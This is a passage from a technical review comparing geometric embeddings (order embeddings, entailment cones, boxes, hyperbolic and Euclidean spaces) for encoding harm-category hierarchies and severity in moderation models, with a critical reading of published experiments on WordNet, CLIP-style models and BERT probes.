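The orthogonal construction needs one axis per edge. SingGuard's taxonomy has somewhat over 115 edges if each category has one parent. Such a tree would fit exactly, in squared distance, into the 3,072-number vector that LionGuard 2 uses for each message. That would leave more than 2,900 axes for severity and everything else the vector has to encode.

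Much larger hierarchies can fit approximately. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved that any n points in Euclidean space fit into on the order of (log n)/ε² dimensions with an extra distortion of 1 + ε, as *Dimension reduction for finite trees in L_1* (2011) recalls. The "unlimited" dimensions in Matoušek's bound are therefore a modest number in practice, because making the tree a thousand times larger adds only a fixed number of dimensions. The 2011 paper proves a similar result for trees under city-block distance, where on the order of log n dimensions are enough for a distortion of 1 + ε.

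Patil and colleagues list limited capacity for large taxonomies as a main weakness of flat embeddings in language models. This objection is sound for embeddings with two, five or ten dimensions, but lack of room is a weak reason to expect a flat space with thousands of dimensions to fail on a harm taxonomy. Nickel and Kiela also give a reason to prefer a curved space that doesn't depend on room: a space whose shape suits hierarchies might let a model learn them with fewer parameters and generalise better to relations it has not seen. Only training a model in such a space can show whether it has these benefits.

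## Ways to encode one-way relations such as entailment

The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A in both flat and curved space. Entailment runs one way. For example, pension theft implies fraud, but not the reverse. A space could therefore reproduce every step count in a harm taxonomy without showing which of two categories includes the other. Pairs with different relations can also have the same step count. In the toy tree, the refund claim is two steps from both the root, which includes it, and the pension theft, which does not.

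One way to encode direction is to combine distance with a second quantity. Nickel and Kiela trained their Poincaré embeddings on symmetric distances, then multiplied the distance d(u, v) by 1 + α(|u| − |v|) when testing whether u includes v. A positive α favours pairs in which u lies nearer the centre than v. Ganea and colleagues object that this is a heuristic, needed because distance itself can't encode direction. The alternative is to represent each category as a region of the space and "A includes B" as a relation between their regions.

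### Order embeddings

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, store one vector of non-negative numbers per concept. A includes B if every coordinate of B is at least as large as the matching coordinate of A. The origin passes this test against everything, so it stands for the most general concept. The penalty for a pair that should pass is

E(A, B) = Σ max(0, aᵢ − bᵢ)²

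which is zero exactly when A includes B. Training adds up E over the true pairs, and max(0, m − E) over the false ones, so that false pairs fail by at least a margin m. The false pairs are essential, because otherwise the loss is zero when every concept has the same vector.

Two numbers per category are enough to encode the hierarchy of any tree. The first is the category's position on a walk through the tree, branch by branch, from left to right. The second is its position on the same kind of walk from right to left. A category comes after its ancestors on both walks, while two unrelated categories appear in opposite orders.

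| Category | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 1 | 4 |
| False refund claim | 2 | 6 |
| Theft of a pension | 3 | 5 |
| Violence | 4 | 1 |
| Threatening message | 5 | 3 |
| Mass-casualty attack | 6 | 2 |

If we add extortion, which belongs to both fraud and violence, it needs at least 4 in both columns. The point (4.5, 4.5) works, since no other leaf includes it or falls under it. Taxonomies with many shared children can need more columns, but one column per category is always enough. The earlier table with six axes passes the coordinate test, and extortion would get a 1 under fraud, under violence and in a new column of its own.

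Order embeddings cannot represent two categories as disjoint, because taking the larger value in each coordinate of their vectors always gives a point that lies in both categories' regions. In *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*, Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018) prove that if a model turns these regions into probabilities coordinate by coordinate, learning that something is a plant can never lower the probability that it is a dog.

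Vector length also matters. If all vectors have length 1, as with some sentence encoders, one can include another only if the two are identical. Vendrov and colleagues fixed the length in their experiments on matching images with captions, so they had to rank pairs by the size of the penalty.

On WordNet, order embeddings distinguished held-out pairs from corrupted ones with 90.6% accuracy. Replacing the one-way penalty with cosine similarity lowered this to 84.2%. But most of the test could be solved without any learning, since chaining the known links reached 88.2%.

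### Entailment cones

Ganea and colleagues replace these regions with cones. Each category is a point x, and its cone starts at x and opens away from the origin. Two angles decide whether x includes y. The half-aperture ψ(x) says how wide the cone is, and the exterior angle Ξ(x, y) lies between the outward ray through x and the line from x to y. The test is Ξ(x, y) ≤ ψ(x). In flat space,

sin ψ(x) = K / |x|

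cos Ξ(x, y) = x·(y − x) / (|x| |y − x|)

where K is a constant that sets the overall width.

The formula for ψ comes from transitivity. If x includes y and y includes z, then x must include z, so the cone at y has to fit inside the cone at x. In flat space, the sides of every cone, when extended backwards, touch the same ball of radius K around the origin. If a point lies on the side of a larger cone, its own cone therefore shares that side and stays inside the larger cone.

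In the Poincaré ball, the two formulas become

sin ψ(x) = K (1 − |x|²) / |x|

cos Ξ(x, y) = [x·y (1 + |x|²) − |x|² (1 + |y|²)] / [|x| |x − y| √(1 + |x|²|y|² − 2 x·y)]

If r is the hyperbolic distance from the centre, the first formula simplifies to sin ψ = 2K / sinh r. Hyperbolic cones therefore narrow exponentially with distance, while flat ones narrow only in proportion to 1/|x|. Narrower cones leave room for more siblings. MERU, a model that embeds images and captions together, uses the equivalent formula in the Lorentz model, according to *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026). HySAC, a model for separating safe from unsafe images and captions, also uses hyperbolic cones.

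The training loss has the same form as for order embeddings, but the penalty is max(0, Ξ − ψ), the angle by which y lies outside the cone.

The toy taxonomy can be placed in a flat plane with K = 1. Fraud is at distance 2 from the origin, which gives it a half-aperture of 30°. Its two leaves, the refund claim and the pension theft, are at distance 6, on opposite sides of fraud's direction and 15° from it. The exterior angle from fraud to the refund claim is about 22°, which is within fraud's half-aperture, so fraud includes the claim. The exterior angle from the claim to fraud is 173°, and the claim's half-aperture is under 10°, so the claim does not include fraud. The angle from the refund claim to the pension theft is 105°, also outside the claim's half-aperture, and the placement is symmetric, so neither sibling includes the other.

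Transitivity limits ψ to 90°, so no cone can cover more than half of the space, and a root at the origin can't have a cone that covers everything. Ganea and colleagues delete the root and keep all other points outside a small ball around the origin.

Violence can have the same layout on the opposite side of the origin, but its cone then never meets fraud's, so no category can belong to both. Extortion belongs to both, and rotating the violence branch until its axis is 40° from fraud's makes room for it. Along the direction midway between the two axes, the cones then overlap from a distance of about 5.8 outwards, and extortion fits there at distance 6. None of the other leaves falls inside the other branch's cone.

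Flat cones can share a member only if the angle between their axes is less than the sum of their half-apertures, here 60°. Hyperbolic cones are much narrower, which helps with wide trees but makes it harder to give a category two parents. With the small ball that Ganea and colleagues used (radius 0.1), a category halfway to the edge of the Poincaré ball has a half-aperture of about 9°. Seen from the centre, its cone spans only about 3° on each side of its axis. Two such categories can share a child only if they lie within about 6° of each other, so placing extortion under both fraud and violence would force those two categories almost together.

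Cones are transitive by construction, but training doesn't automatically benefit from this. Ganea and colleagues trained on WordNet's direct links in every run and varied how many indirect links they added. In ten dimensions, with half of the indirect links added, hyperbolic cones reached an F1 score of 94.4%, against 84.1% for order embeddings. With no indirect links, hyperbolic cones reached 32.2% and order embeddings 43.0%. An exact fit to the direct links would have implied all the indirect ones, so either training stopped short of that fit or the cones included many concepts that didn't belong.

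Hyperbolic cones are known to mistake a concept's siblings for its parents. *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested them on WordNet pairs. The F-score was 0.898 when the false parents were random concepts, but it fell to 0.383, with a precision of 0.243, when they were mostly siblings. In a harm taxonomy, this error would classify refund claims as a type of pension theft.

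### Boxes

A box embedding stores two vectors per category, one for the lowest corner of a box and one for the highest. A includes B if B's box lies inside A's. Vilnis and colleagues place all boxes inside a cube of volume 1 and treat each box's volume as the probability of its category. The probability of A given B is the volume of the two boxes' overlap divided by the volume of B's box. This ratio is 1 if A includes B.

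| Category | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Fraud | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Violence | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 |
| False refund claim | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Theft of a pension | 0 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.08 |
| Threatening message | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Mass-casualty attack | 0.6 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.02 |
| Extortion | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 |

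The extortion box lies in the strip where the fraud and violence boxes overlap, so the probability of fraud given extortion is 1. The probability of extortion given fraud is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. Boxes can also express that two categories tend to exclude each other. The probability of violence is 0.6 overall but only a third given fraud, and without extortion the two boxes could be disjoint. Order embeddings lack this advantage because their regions extend to infinity and always overlap.

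Training fits these probabilities to the data by maximum likelihood. It stalls when two boxes should overlap but don't, because moving them slightly leaves the overlap at zero and the optimiser has no gradient to follow. Vilnis and colleagues work around this with a substitute loss that shrinks the smallest box enclosing both and enlarges the two boxes until they meet. *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings* (2020) instead treats the boxes' corners as random variables, which fixes several such failures.

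The complement of a box is not a box, so "harm that isn't violent" can't have its own box, although one can still compute its probability by subtraction. Boxes also can't represent a cycle of different categories that include one another, but a consistent taxonomy has no such cycles. Zhang, Boratko and colleagues (2022) set out to remove this limitation in *Modeling Transitivity and Cyclicity in Directed Graphs via Binary Code Box Embeddings*.

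### Half-spaces

A linear probe with a threshold defines a half-space, the region where its score is above the threshold. In flat space, half-spaces can represent almost no hierarchy, because one lies inside another only if their boundaries are parallel and they face the same way. If the half-spaces for refund claims and pension theft both lie inside the one for fraud, all three boundaries are parallel, so one of those two must contain the other, even though neither category is a type of the other. Separate linear probes for fraud and pension theft will therefore generally classify some vectors as pension theft but not as fraud, though real texts may never produce those vectors.

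Xiong, Cochez and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperbolic Embedding Inference for Structured Multi-Label Prediction*, use hyperbolic space, where infinitely many non-parallel boundaries never cross. They store one point c per label. It fixes a boundary that, in the Poincaré ball, is part of a sphere with its centre o at distance (1 + |c|²)/(2|c|) from the origin and a radius ρ of (1 − |c|²)/(2|c|). Label A includes label B if B's sphere lies inside A's, and the labels exclude each other if the spheres are disjoint. The two losses are

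max(0, |o_B − o_A| + ρ_B − ρ_A) for inclusion

max(0, ρ_A + ρ_B − |o_A − o_B|) for exclusion

Two overlapping half-spaces can both contain a smaller one, so extortion can be placed inside both fraud and violence, as long as those two are not also required to exclude each other. The method adds exclusion only between siblings that share no descendant.

Across 12 datasets, mostly about gene function, the hyperbolic model had an average rank of 1.75 for precision, against 3.5 for a box model. It was trained on only 30% of the constraints. Much of its advantage seems to come from the exclusion loss, which the box model lacked. When trained with inclusion alone, the hyperbolic model was no longer significantly more precise, though it still broke fewer constraints.

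Language models may represent concepts as intersections of several half-spaces, as Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes.

### Light cones

Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, borrow their regions from relativity. They give each concept a position in a plane and a time. A includes B if B lies in A's future light cone, which means that

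t_B − t_A > |x_B − x_A|

All light cones have the same width, unlike entailment cones. The positions start random and stay fixed at first, while the times start at zero. The algorithm goes through the true pairs and, whenever a pair fails the test, moves the more specific concept to a later time until the pair passes.

This rule uses no false pairs, so unrelated concepts can end up in each other's light cones. To recover the hierarchy, the team therefore takes a concept's parent to be the event in its past light cone with the smallest value of (t_B − t_A)² − |x_B − x_A|², then finds that event's parent, and so on up to the root. At first this recovers about 90% of the hierarchies. A repair step then moves each misplaced concept almost onto the edge of its parent's light cone, and repeats until all the hierarchies are recovered.

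The embedding perfectly reconstructs the hierarchy of 82,115 WordNet nouns in three dimensions. However, the team kept exactly one hierarchy per noun, which turned the data into a tree, and tested the embedding on the same links used to build it. The result therefore shows only that the embedding can store a tree, which is easy to do. The two-column numbering above also reconstructs any tree perfectly, and it is a light-cone embedding with one dimension of space. If the columns are p and q, setting t = (p + q)/2 and x = (p − q)/2 turns the coordinate test into the light-cone test.

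Concepts with two parents are harder for this method to represent, since each concept has only one nearest event in its past. In the mammal subtree, which has only one such concept, Anabalón and colleagues count a second parent if it lies within 10⁻⁶ of the first, and they move the two parents until this holds. A harm taxonomy with many cross-links would need many of these adjustments, each placing categories close together that may have little else in common.

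### From lookup tables to text encoders

Most of these embeddings are lookup tables: they hold one entry per known concept and have nothing for a new message. He and colleagues build the hierarchy into a text encoder instead. They take small sentence encoders with 23 to 109 million parameters and remove any layer that fixes the length of the output. They then retrain the whole encoder with two losses in a Poincaré ball large enough to contain its outputs. For a concept e, its parent e⁺ and a false parent e⁻, the losses are

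max(0, d(e, e⁺) − d(e, e⁻) + α)

max(0, ‖e⁺‖ − ‖e‖ + β)

where ‖e‖ is the hyperbolic distance from the centre. The first loss pulls a concept closer to its parent than to the false parent, and the second puts the parent nearer the centre. To test whether a is a kind of b, the team computes −(d(a, b) + λ(‖b‖ − ‖a‖)) and compares it with a threshold. This is again distance plus a correction for the radius, but now training shapes the radius too.

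On WordNet links withheld from training, the encoders reached F-scores of 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 for the same models with an ordinary classifier on top. They also performed well when the false parents were siblings. They did less well on other subjects. An encoder trained on WordNet scored 0.70 on a hierarchy of diseases with random false parents and 0.57 with siblings. He and colleagues did not measure how much general language ability the models lost in retraining.

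Later encoders extend the idea. *Language Models as Ontology Encoders* (2025) introduces OnT, which also preserves logical relations between concepts. OnT has a separate loss for conjunction, according to *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025). This suits categories such as extortion if they are defined as a combination of two others. *Hierarchical Mamba Meets Hyperbolic Geometry* (2025) uses a different network architecture and also places general concepts near the origin. *HypRAG* (2026) builds hyperbolic encoders for document search and warns that the usual averaging of token vectors into one text vector distorts the radius.

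*Peeling the Matryoshka* (Kim and Joe, 2026) keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a small probe with the order-embedding loss. Given 8,033 Wikipedia topics, the probe rebuilds a hierarchy that scores 0.885 on a measure of overall structural similarity, but only about 11% of its links are exactly right, and it finds only about 11% of the true links. Link accuracy matters more for moderation, where the parent category may determine which rule applies. Even without the probe, a simple measure on the frozen embeddings correctly identified the more general concept in 69% of parent-child pairs and in 91% of pairs at least two levels apart. Encoders therefore contain some information about generality even without being trained on hierarchies.

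### The radius can't stand for both specificity and severity

In order embeddings, entailment cones and hyperbolic half-spaces, a category always lies further from the origin than the categories that include it. Distance from the origin therefore represents specificity, and a catastrophic harm is not necessarily further out than a mild one.

In the toy taxonomy, the refund claim has grade 1 and the pension theft grade 3. If the radius is the grade, fraud has to lie within radius 1 to include the refund claim, so it can be graded only by its mildest member. Grading fraud by its worst case would put it at radius 3, and grading it by its average would put it at radius 2, both too far out to include the refund claim. Adding detail also raises the grade. "A false refund claim for a toaster" is more specific than "a false refund claim", so it must lie further out and count as worse. For the same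 reason, a broad category such as mass killing has to count as milder than every one of its subtypes.

The radius is only a rough measure even of specificity. In the encoder of He and colleagues, the correlation between a WordNet concept's radius and its depth is 0.346, so a straight-line fit explains about 12% of the variation. For hyperbolic cones, the correlation is 0.245. "Berry" is one level deeper than "computer" but has a smaller radius (16.6 versus 17.5). The training loss compares a concept only with its own parent, so it does not align radii across branches. A severity score based on the radius would have the same offsets between branches.

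Other schemes encode generality without using the radius. Box embeddings use volume, which can't represent severity either, because a subcategory's box never has more volume than its parent's. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2025) represents each concept as a linear subspace, with more dimensions for more general concepts.

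Severity therefore needs a separate coordinate, as before. In an order embedding, the inclusion test has to exclude that coordinate, or the same conflict returns. Boxes can include it in the test if it holds a range instead of a single grade. For example, fraud would span grades 1 to 3 and violence 2 to 4, and each leaf would have its own grade within its parent's range. Extortion, which belongs to both categories, would have to lie between 2 and 3. If some extortion deserves a 4, fraud's range has to extend to 4, which is correct because a kind of fraud would then be that severe.

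## Tests of hyperbolic against Euclidean embeddings

Euclidean space needs only about a hundred dimensions to represent a harm taxonomy, so the argument for hyperbolic space depends on how well models learn in it. Much of the evidence usually cited for a hyperbolic advantage traces back to one experiment on word meanings.

### The WordNet experiment of 2017

Nickel and Kiela took 82,115 nouns from WordNet and 743,241 pairs in which one noun is a kind of the other, either directly or through intermediate steps. They gave each noun a random vector near the centre and trained the vectors to increase, for each related pair (u, v), the ratio

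e^(−d(u, v)) / Σ e^(−d(u, v′))

where v′ runs over a random sample of ten nouns unrelated to u. This pulls related nouns closer together than unrelated ones. For the hyperbolic embeddings, d was the Poincaré distance, and for the flat ones it was the squared straight-line distance.

To test the result, they ranked v by its distance from u among all the nouns unrelated to u. Rank 1 means v is closer to u than every unrelated noun is. They also computed the mean average precision (MAP), which is 1 when all related nouns rank above all unrelated ones.

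In five dimensions, the Poincaré embeddings had a mean rank of 4.9 and a MAP of 0.823, while the Euclidean embeddings had a mean rank of 3,542 and a MAP of 0.024. With 200 dimensions, the Euclidean embeddings improved to a mean rank of 1,157 and a MAP of 0.168, still far worse than the five-dimensional Poincaré embeddings. On links withheld from training, the 200-dimensional Euclidean embeddings had a MAP of 0.490, compared with 0.855 for the Poincaré embeddings.

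The Euclidean scores look odd. The Euclidean embeddings did better on links held out of training than on links from the training data, although the two tests covered different nouns. They also did well on the paper's other datasets. On a network of 18,772 astrophysics co-authors, they scored 0.376 against 0.703 for the hyperbolic embeddings in ten dimensions, but 0.989 against 0.990 in 100.

### The re-run of 2021

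In *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, Bansal and Benton (2021) repeated the reconstruction test with Nickel and Kiela's released code. They tuned the learning rate separately for each geometry and chose a rate ten times higher for the hyperbolic embeddings. The table gives the MAP from both studies.

| Dimensions | Flat, 2017 | Flat, 2021 | Poincaré, 2017 | Poincaré, 2021 |
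|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.823 | 0.856 |
| 20 | 0.087 | 0.112 | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| 50 | 0.140 | 0.889 | 0.860 | 0.893 |
| 100 | 0.162 | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.892 |
| 200 | 0.168 | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.893 |

With 20 dimensions or fewer, the hyperbolic embeddings perform much better than the Euclidean ones. At 50 dimensions the two have equal MAP, but the Euclidean embeddings have a better mean rank (1.8 against 4.9). At 100 dimensions and above, the Euclidean embeddings are better on both measures. Repeating the 50-dimensional runs with different random seeds changed MAP by less than one point out of 100.

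The most likely cause of the old gap is a limit on the length of the Euclidean vectors. Nickel and Kiela had said on the code's GitHub page that a regularisation method, which they did not name, worsened the original Euclidean embeddings, and that the released code disables it by default. Poincaré vectors must be shorter than 1, so Bansal and Benton guessed that the Euclidean vectors had been subject to the same limit. When they imposed it, the MAP at 100 dimensions fell from 0.917 to about 0.12, close to the 2017 figure. A limit of 2 gave 0.383, and a limit of 5 did not reduce performance.

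The training formula suggests that the limit matters so much because it left the flat embeddings with too narrow a range of distances, even though they had plenty of dimensions. In a flat ball of radius 1, the squared distance d can't exceed 4, so e^(−d) is at most about 55 times larger for the nearest noun than for the farthest. Poincaré vectors fill the same ball, but they can come within 0.00001 of its edge, which is a hyperbolic distance of 12.2 from the centre, so distances between them can reach about 24.

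Bansal and Benton did not repeat the test on withheld links, because its code and data split were not public. The 2017 claim that hyperbolic embeddings generalise better is therefore still open, though its Euclidean baseline may have had the same handicap. The old figures are also still cited. The survey by Patil and colleagues says that a 2-dimensional hyperbolic model captured the WordNet nouns better than a 200-dimensional Euclidean one. But Nickel and Kiela's results for the full set of nouns start at five dimensions, and the re-run overturned the 200-dimensional baseline.

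For harm taxonomies, which are far smaller than WordNet, the high-dimensional results are the relevant ones.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The WordNet case shows how a detail of training can pass for an effect of geometry. A comparison of the two geometries should match six things:

- the number of dimensions, ideally at several sizes, since the winner can change with size
- the effort spent on tuning, with separate settings for each geometry where they need them
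- the number of parameters and the amount of computation
- nonlinearity, because the map into hyperbolic space bends the vectors, and a flat model may gain from a bend too
- the distance function, since squared and plain distances behave differently, and squared flat distances can hold any tree exactly
- numerical precision, along with any limits on vector length

The 2017 experiment used the same number of dimensions for both embeddings but probably limited the length of only the Euclidean vectors. It also compared squared Euclidean distance with unsquared hyperbolic distance. Rounding was not a problem, since 12.2 is well within the range that 64-bit numbers can handle. The re-run removed the length limit and tuned at least the learning rate for both embeddings.

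### Image-text models

OpenAI's CLIP maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space. Training brings each image closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. CLIP scales every vector to length 1 and compares vectors by cosine similarity. MERU, its hyperbolic counterpart, maps each vector into hyperbolic space with the exponential map, which keeps the vector's direction and turns its length into hyperbolic distance from the centre. MERU also adds an entailment loss that pushes each image into the cone of its caption, on the assumption that captions are more general than images.

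Chou and Alam (2024), in *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, built a flat rival called EuCLIP. It uses squared straight-line distance and flat entailment cones. It also drops the final layer normalisation, a step that gives every vector a standard size before the last linear map and so restricts the lengths the embedding can have. They trained all three models on the same data, with these results in percent:

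| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval | Average over 38 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuCLIP | 35.17 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| CLIP | 34.73 | 25.7 | 34.9 |
| MERU | 33.84 | 25.6 | 34.2 |

This table is a weak test of geometry because EuCLIP and MERU differ in distance function and normalisation as well as curvature, and because Chou and Alam tuned EuCLIP but kept MERU's published settings. Restoring the final normalisation in EuCLIP cut its ImageNet accuracy to 29.48%, a drop much larger than the gap between the two models.

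Their experiments with a smaller model are fairer because they include pairs that differ only in geometry. With squared distance, no final normalisation and the entailment loss, the flat version scored 28.41% on ImageNet and the hyperbolic one 27.51%. Without the entailment loss, the scores were 27.66% and 25.71%. With plain distance and normalisation, they were 25.09% and 24.58%. The flat version scored higher each time, by no more than two points, but without repeated runs it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to chance.

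Classification accuracy is a weak test of hierarchy, so Chou and Alam also moved in steps from an image's vector to the centre and retrieved the nearest caption at each one. If the space is hierarchical, the captions should become more general along the way. For a photo of avocado toast, EuCLIP went from "avocado toast served on white plate" to "healthy eating" to "food". None of the three models returned significantly more distinct captions than the others, although EuCLIP returned more after the width of its cones was adjusted. The test is more an illustration than a measurement, but it gives no sign that MERU encodes more hierarchy.

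MERU learns its curvature, −c, with c limited to between 0.1 and 10. In every hyperbolic model that Chou and Alam trained at their main scale, and in the published versions of MERU, c fell to the minimum of 0.1. At that value, the space is almost flat near the centre. Two points at distance 1 from the centre, in perpendicular directions, are 1.426 apart, compared with 1.414 in flat space.

Chou and Alam take this as a sign that curvature doesn't help. Ramasinghe (2024), in *Accept the Modality Gap*, also finds that hyperbolic versions of CLIP perform well only when the space is nearly flat, but attributes this to the training objective. On this account, pulling each image towards its caption destroys the hierarchy that the entailment loss is meant to build, and a different objective could make better use of the space.

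Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, tested whether curvature matters in four such models: MERU, HyCoCLIP, ARGENT and PHyCLIP. They trained each in two sizes on about three million captioned images, and the curvature parameter c reached its minimum within the first tenth of training. They then removed the exponential map from the trained models and used straight-line distances. Average classification accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points and average retrieval by at most 0.23. The published versions of MERU and HyCoCLIP, trained on far more data, were equally unaffected.

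Curvature could have shaped the vectors during training, before the map was deleted, so Byrman and colleagues also trained a Euclidean version of each model from scratch, with the same losses, weights, data and schedule. The Euclidean versions had higher average classification accuracy in 6 of 8 cases and better retrieval in 7 of 8. On measures that score a wrong answer by its distance from the right one in the WordNet tree, they did better in 30 of 40 comparisons, worse in 9 and the same in 1. The team trained each model only once and doesn't conclude that Euclidean space is better, since all the scores are close.

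This is the best-matched of the image-text comparisons. The paired models differ only in their embedding space, and the Euclidean models used settings that other researchers had chosen for hyperbolic ones, so any bias in tuning should favour the hyperbolic models. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion with different measurements. HySAC, the safety model mentioned earlier, follows the same design, and its Euclidean ablation is best discussed with the other safety models.

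The entailment cones also provide limited information. In the models that use them, every caption's half-aperture is stuck at its maximum of 90°, so each caption's cone covers half the space. This is true of any point within about 0.63 of the centre. Chou and Alam point out that cones in this region may not be transitive, and transitivity is the main reason to represent a taxonomy with cones.

These models ended up not using strong curvature, so their performance isn't evidence for hyperbolic space. The findings don't rule out that a model could benefit from strong curvature.

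### Probes on BERT

A probe can be hyperbolic even if the model's own embedding space is Euclidean. In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) used such a probe to try to recover dependency trees from BERT, an early Google language model. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on.

The usual probe multiplies each activation h by a matrix trained so that squared distances between words match the number of steps between them in the tree. The Poincaré probe multiplies h by a matrix P, applies the exponential map, multiplies the result by a second matrix Q using hyperbolic matrix multiplication, and uses squared hyperbolic distances instead. The main score is the percentage of the tree's edges that the probe recovers.

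On BERT's seventh layer, the Poincaré probe recovered 83.7% of edges, compared with 79.9% for the flat linear probe. The paper's appendix adds flat probes that have two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As controls, the researchers ran the same probes on random vectors and on word vectors computed without sentence context, neither of which contains the tree.

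| Probe | BERT | Context-free vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, linear | 79.9 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| Flat, with ReLU | 84.0 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| Flat, with sigmoid | 84.5 | 29.8 | 22.0 |
| Flat, with tanh | 84.0 | 29.6 | 22.2 |
| Poincaré | 83.7 | 25.8 | 19.9 |

Placing any of the three nonlinear functions between the Euclidean probe's two matrices closes the gap with the Poincaré probe. Without such a function, the two matrices are equivalent to one, so the second adds nothing. With it, the probe can stretch some parts of the space more than others. The Poincaré probe is already nonlinear, because hyperbolic distance is a nonlinear function of the vectors that enter the exponential map. Its improvement on BERT could therefore come from nonlinearity, whether or not BERT stores its trees in hyperbolic form.

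A second task shows that differences of this size can come from something about the probes or their training other than curvature. In this task, the probes predicted each word's depth in the tree from its squared distance to the centre. By the paper's formulas, a word's hyperbolic distance from the centre is exactly twice the length of QPh, so the Poincaré probe predicts depth in the same way as a linear probe, up to a constant factor. Yet it identified the top word of the tree in 91.3% of sentences, compared with 88.0% for the flat probe.

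The controls favour the Poincaré probe. A good probe should score low on vectors that don't contain the tree, since a high score would mean that the probe had learned to parse by itself. The Poincaré probe scores 57.9 points higher on BERT than on the context-free vectors, compared with a difference of 54.5 points for the ReLU probe. However, Chen and colleagues say they can't conclude that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic.

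The gap is much wider in two dimensions, where a flat probe trained on both tasks recovered 24.3% of edges and a Poincaré probe recovered 40.5%. This fits the theory, since trees crowd badly in a flat plane. But the flat probe in this comparison had no added nonlinearity. Both results are also poor, since the larger probes recovered between 43% and 49% of edges from vectors that contained only word order.

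The same paper has an experiment closer to severity. The probe learned one point for positive sentiment and one for negative, and classified film reviews by how far their words lay from each. On the ninth layer, the Poincaré version was 84.9% accurate and the flat version 81.7%. On the tenth, they were 84.2% and 83.5% accurate. The paper tested nonlinear flat probes only on the parsing task, so it has no control to settle the same doubt here.

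### Hyperbolic language models

*HELM* (2025) introduces a family of language models built entirely in hyperbolic space and trained from scratch, with hyperbolic versions of standard components such as positional encoding and normalisation. One variant contains several expert modules, each with its own curvature. The paper reports gains over the Euclidean architectures behind LLaMA and DeepSeek, the largest being 4%. A difference of this size is hard to attribute to curvature without matched tuning and repeated runs.

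*What Survives Composition?* (2026), a survey of hyperbolic networks, reports that these models have reached a billion parameters, but that it is still unclear how any advantage changes with more training. For a fair test, it recommends matching active parameters and training computation, comparing optimiser tuning and memory use, and reporting how much results vary between random seeds and how often training fails.

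A comparison matched on all those points could establish a gain without explaining it, so the survey proposes a sharper experiment. It would hold word frequency and sentence length fixed while varying how deeply the sentences are nested or how specific their concepts are. The next steps would be to record which layers place their vectors far enough from the origin for curvature to matter, then remove the hyperbolic operations from those layers. If the model's advantage is largest on deeply nested text and disappears when those operations are removed, hierarchy is a plausible reason for it. The image-text models would have failed at the second step, because their vectors stayed too close to the origin.

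Fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute than training a new one, and the survey suggests starting there, with small trainable add-ons called low-rank adapters. HypLoRA already places such adapters in hyperbolic space. In another example of fine-tuning, He and colleagues retrained text encoders in a Poincaré ball. These did better than the same encoders with an ordinary classifier, but the difference may not be due to geometry, because He and colleagues also changed the training loss and retrained the whole encoder.

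### A matched pair of probes

The most favourable recent result for curvature comes from *Hesitation Has a Geometry* by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026). They trained probes to order a language model's activations by how uncertain the model is about its next token. Where uncertainty was high, they nudged the activation in the probe's direction for confidence, then checked whether the model solved more maths problems.

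The hyperbolic probe is a small neural network with 128 outputs, followed by the exponential map. The Euclidean probe omits the map but is otherwise trained the same way, so both are nonlinear and have the same dimensions and almost the same number of parameters. The team also matched the typical size of the nudges. Across three models and two sets of problems, the hyperbolic probe raised average accuracy by 0.64 points, while the Euclidean probe lowered it by 0.21. In 5,457 attempts, the hyperbolic probe fixed 93 answers and broke 64, while the Euclidean probe fixed 73 and broke 85.

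This comparison does well on most of the list but not on tuning. The team chose the step length that worked best for the hyperbolic probe on practice problems, then gave the Euclidean probe a step of matching size without searching for the one that suited it best. The 0.64-point gain also comes from the same trained probe that the team used to choose the step. The average gain over three trained probes is 0.50 points.

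The two versions also differ in how they move points. The hyperbolic probe moves each point towards a fixed point on the boundary, so the direction depends on where the point starts. The Euclidean probe moves every point in its output space in the same direction, but it could also vary the direction by moving each point towards a fixed point. The hyperbolic probe's advantage may therefore come from the varying direction rather than the curvature.

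Zhang and colleagues motivate their method with the tree-like branching of mathematical reasoning, but they don't test whether either probe recovers a tree. The probes learn an order from confident to uncertain, which, like severity, can be represented on a single line.

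## Hierarchy inside ordinary language models

Standard language models represent text as vectors in flat (Euclidean) space and are trained to predict the next token, not to learn taxonomies. Their vectors still show hierarchical patterns, but researchers disagree about how much of this comes from meaning and how much would appear with any set of categories.

### Steps perpendicular to the parent

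Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study the last stage of a language model, where it has condensed the text so far into one vector. The model also has a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding, which is the same for every text. The dot product of the text vector and a token's unembedding is that token's score, or logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

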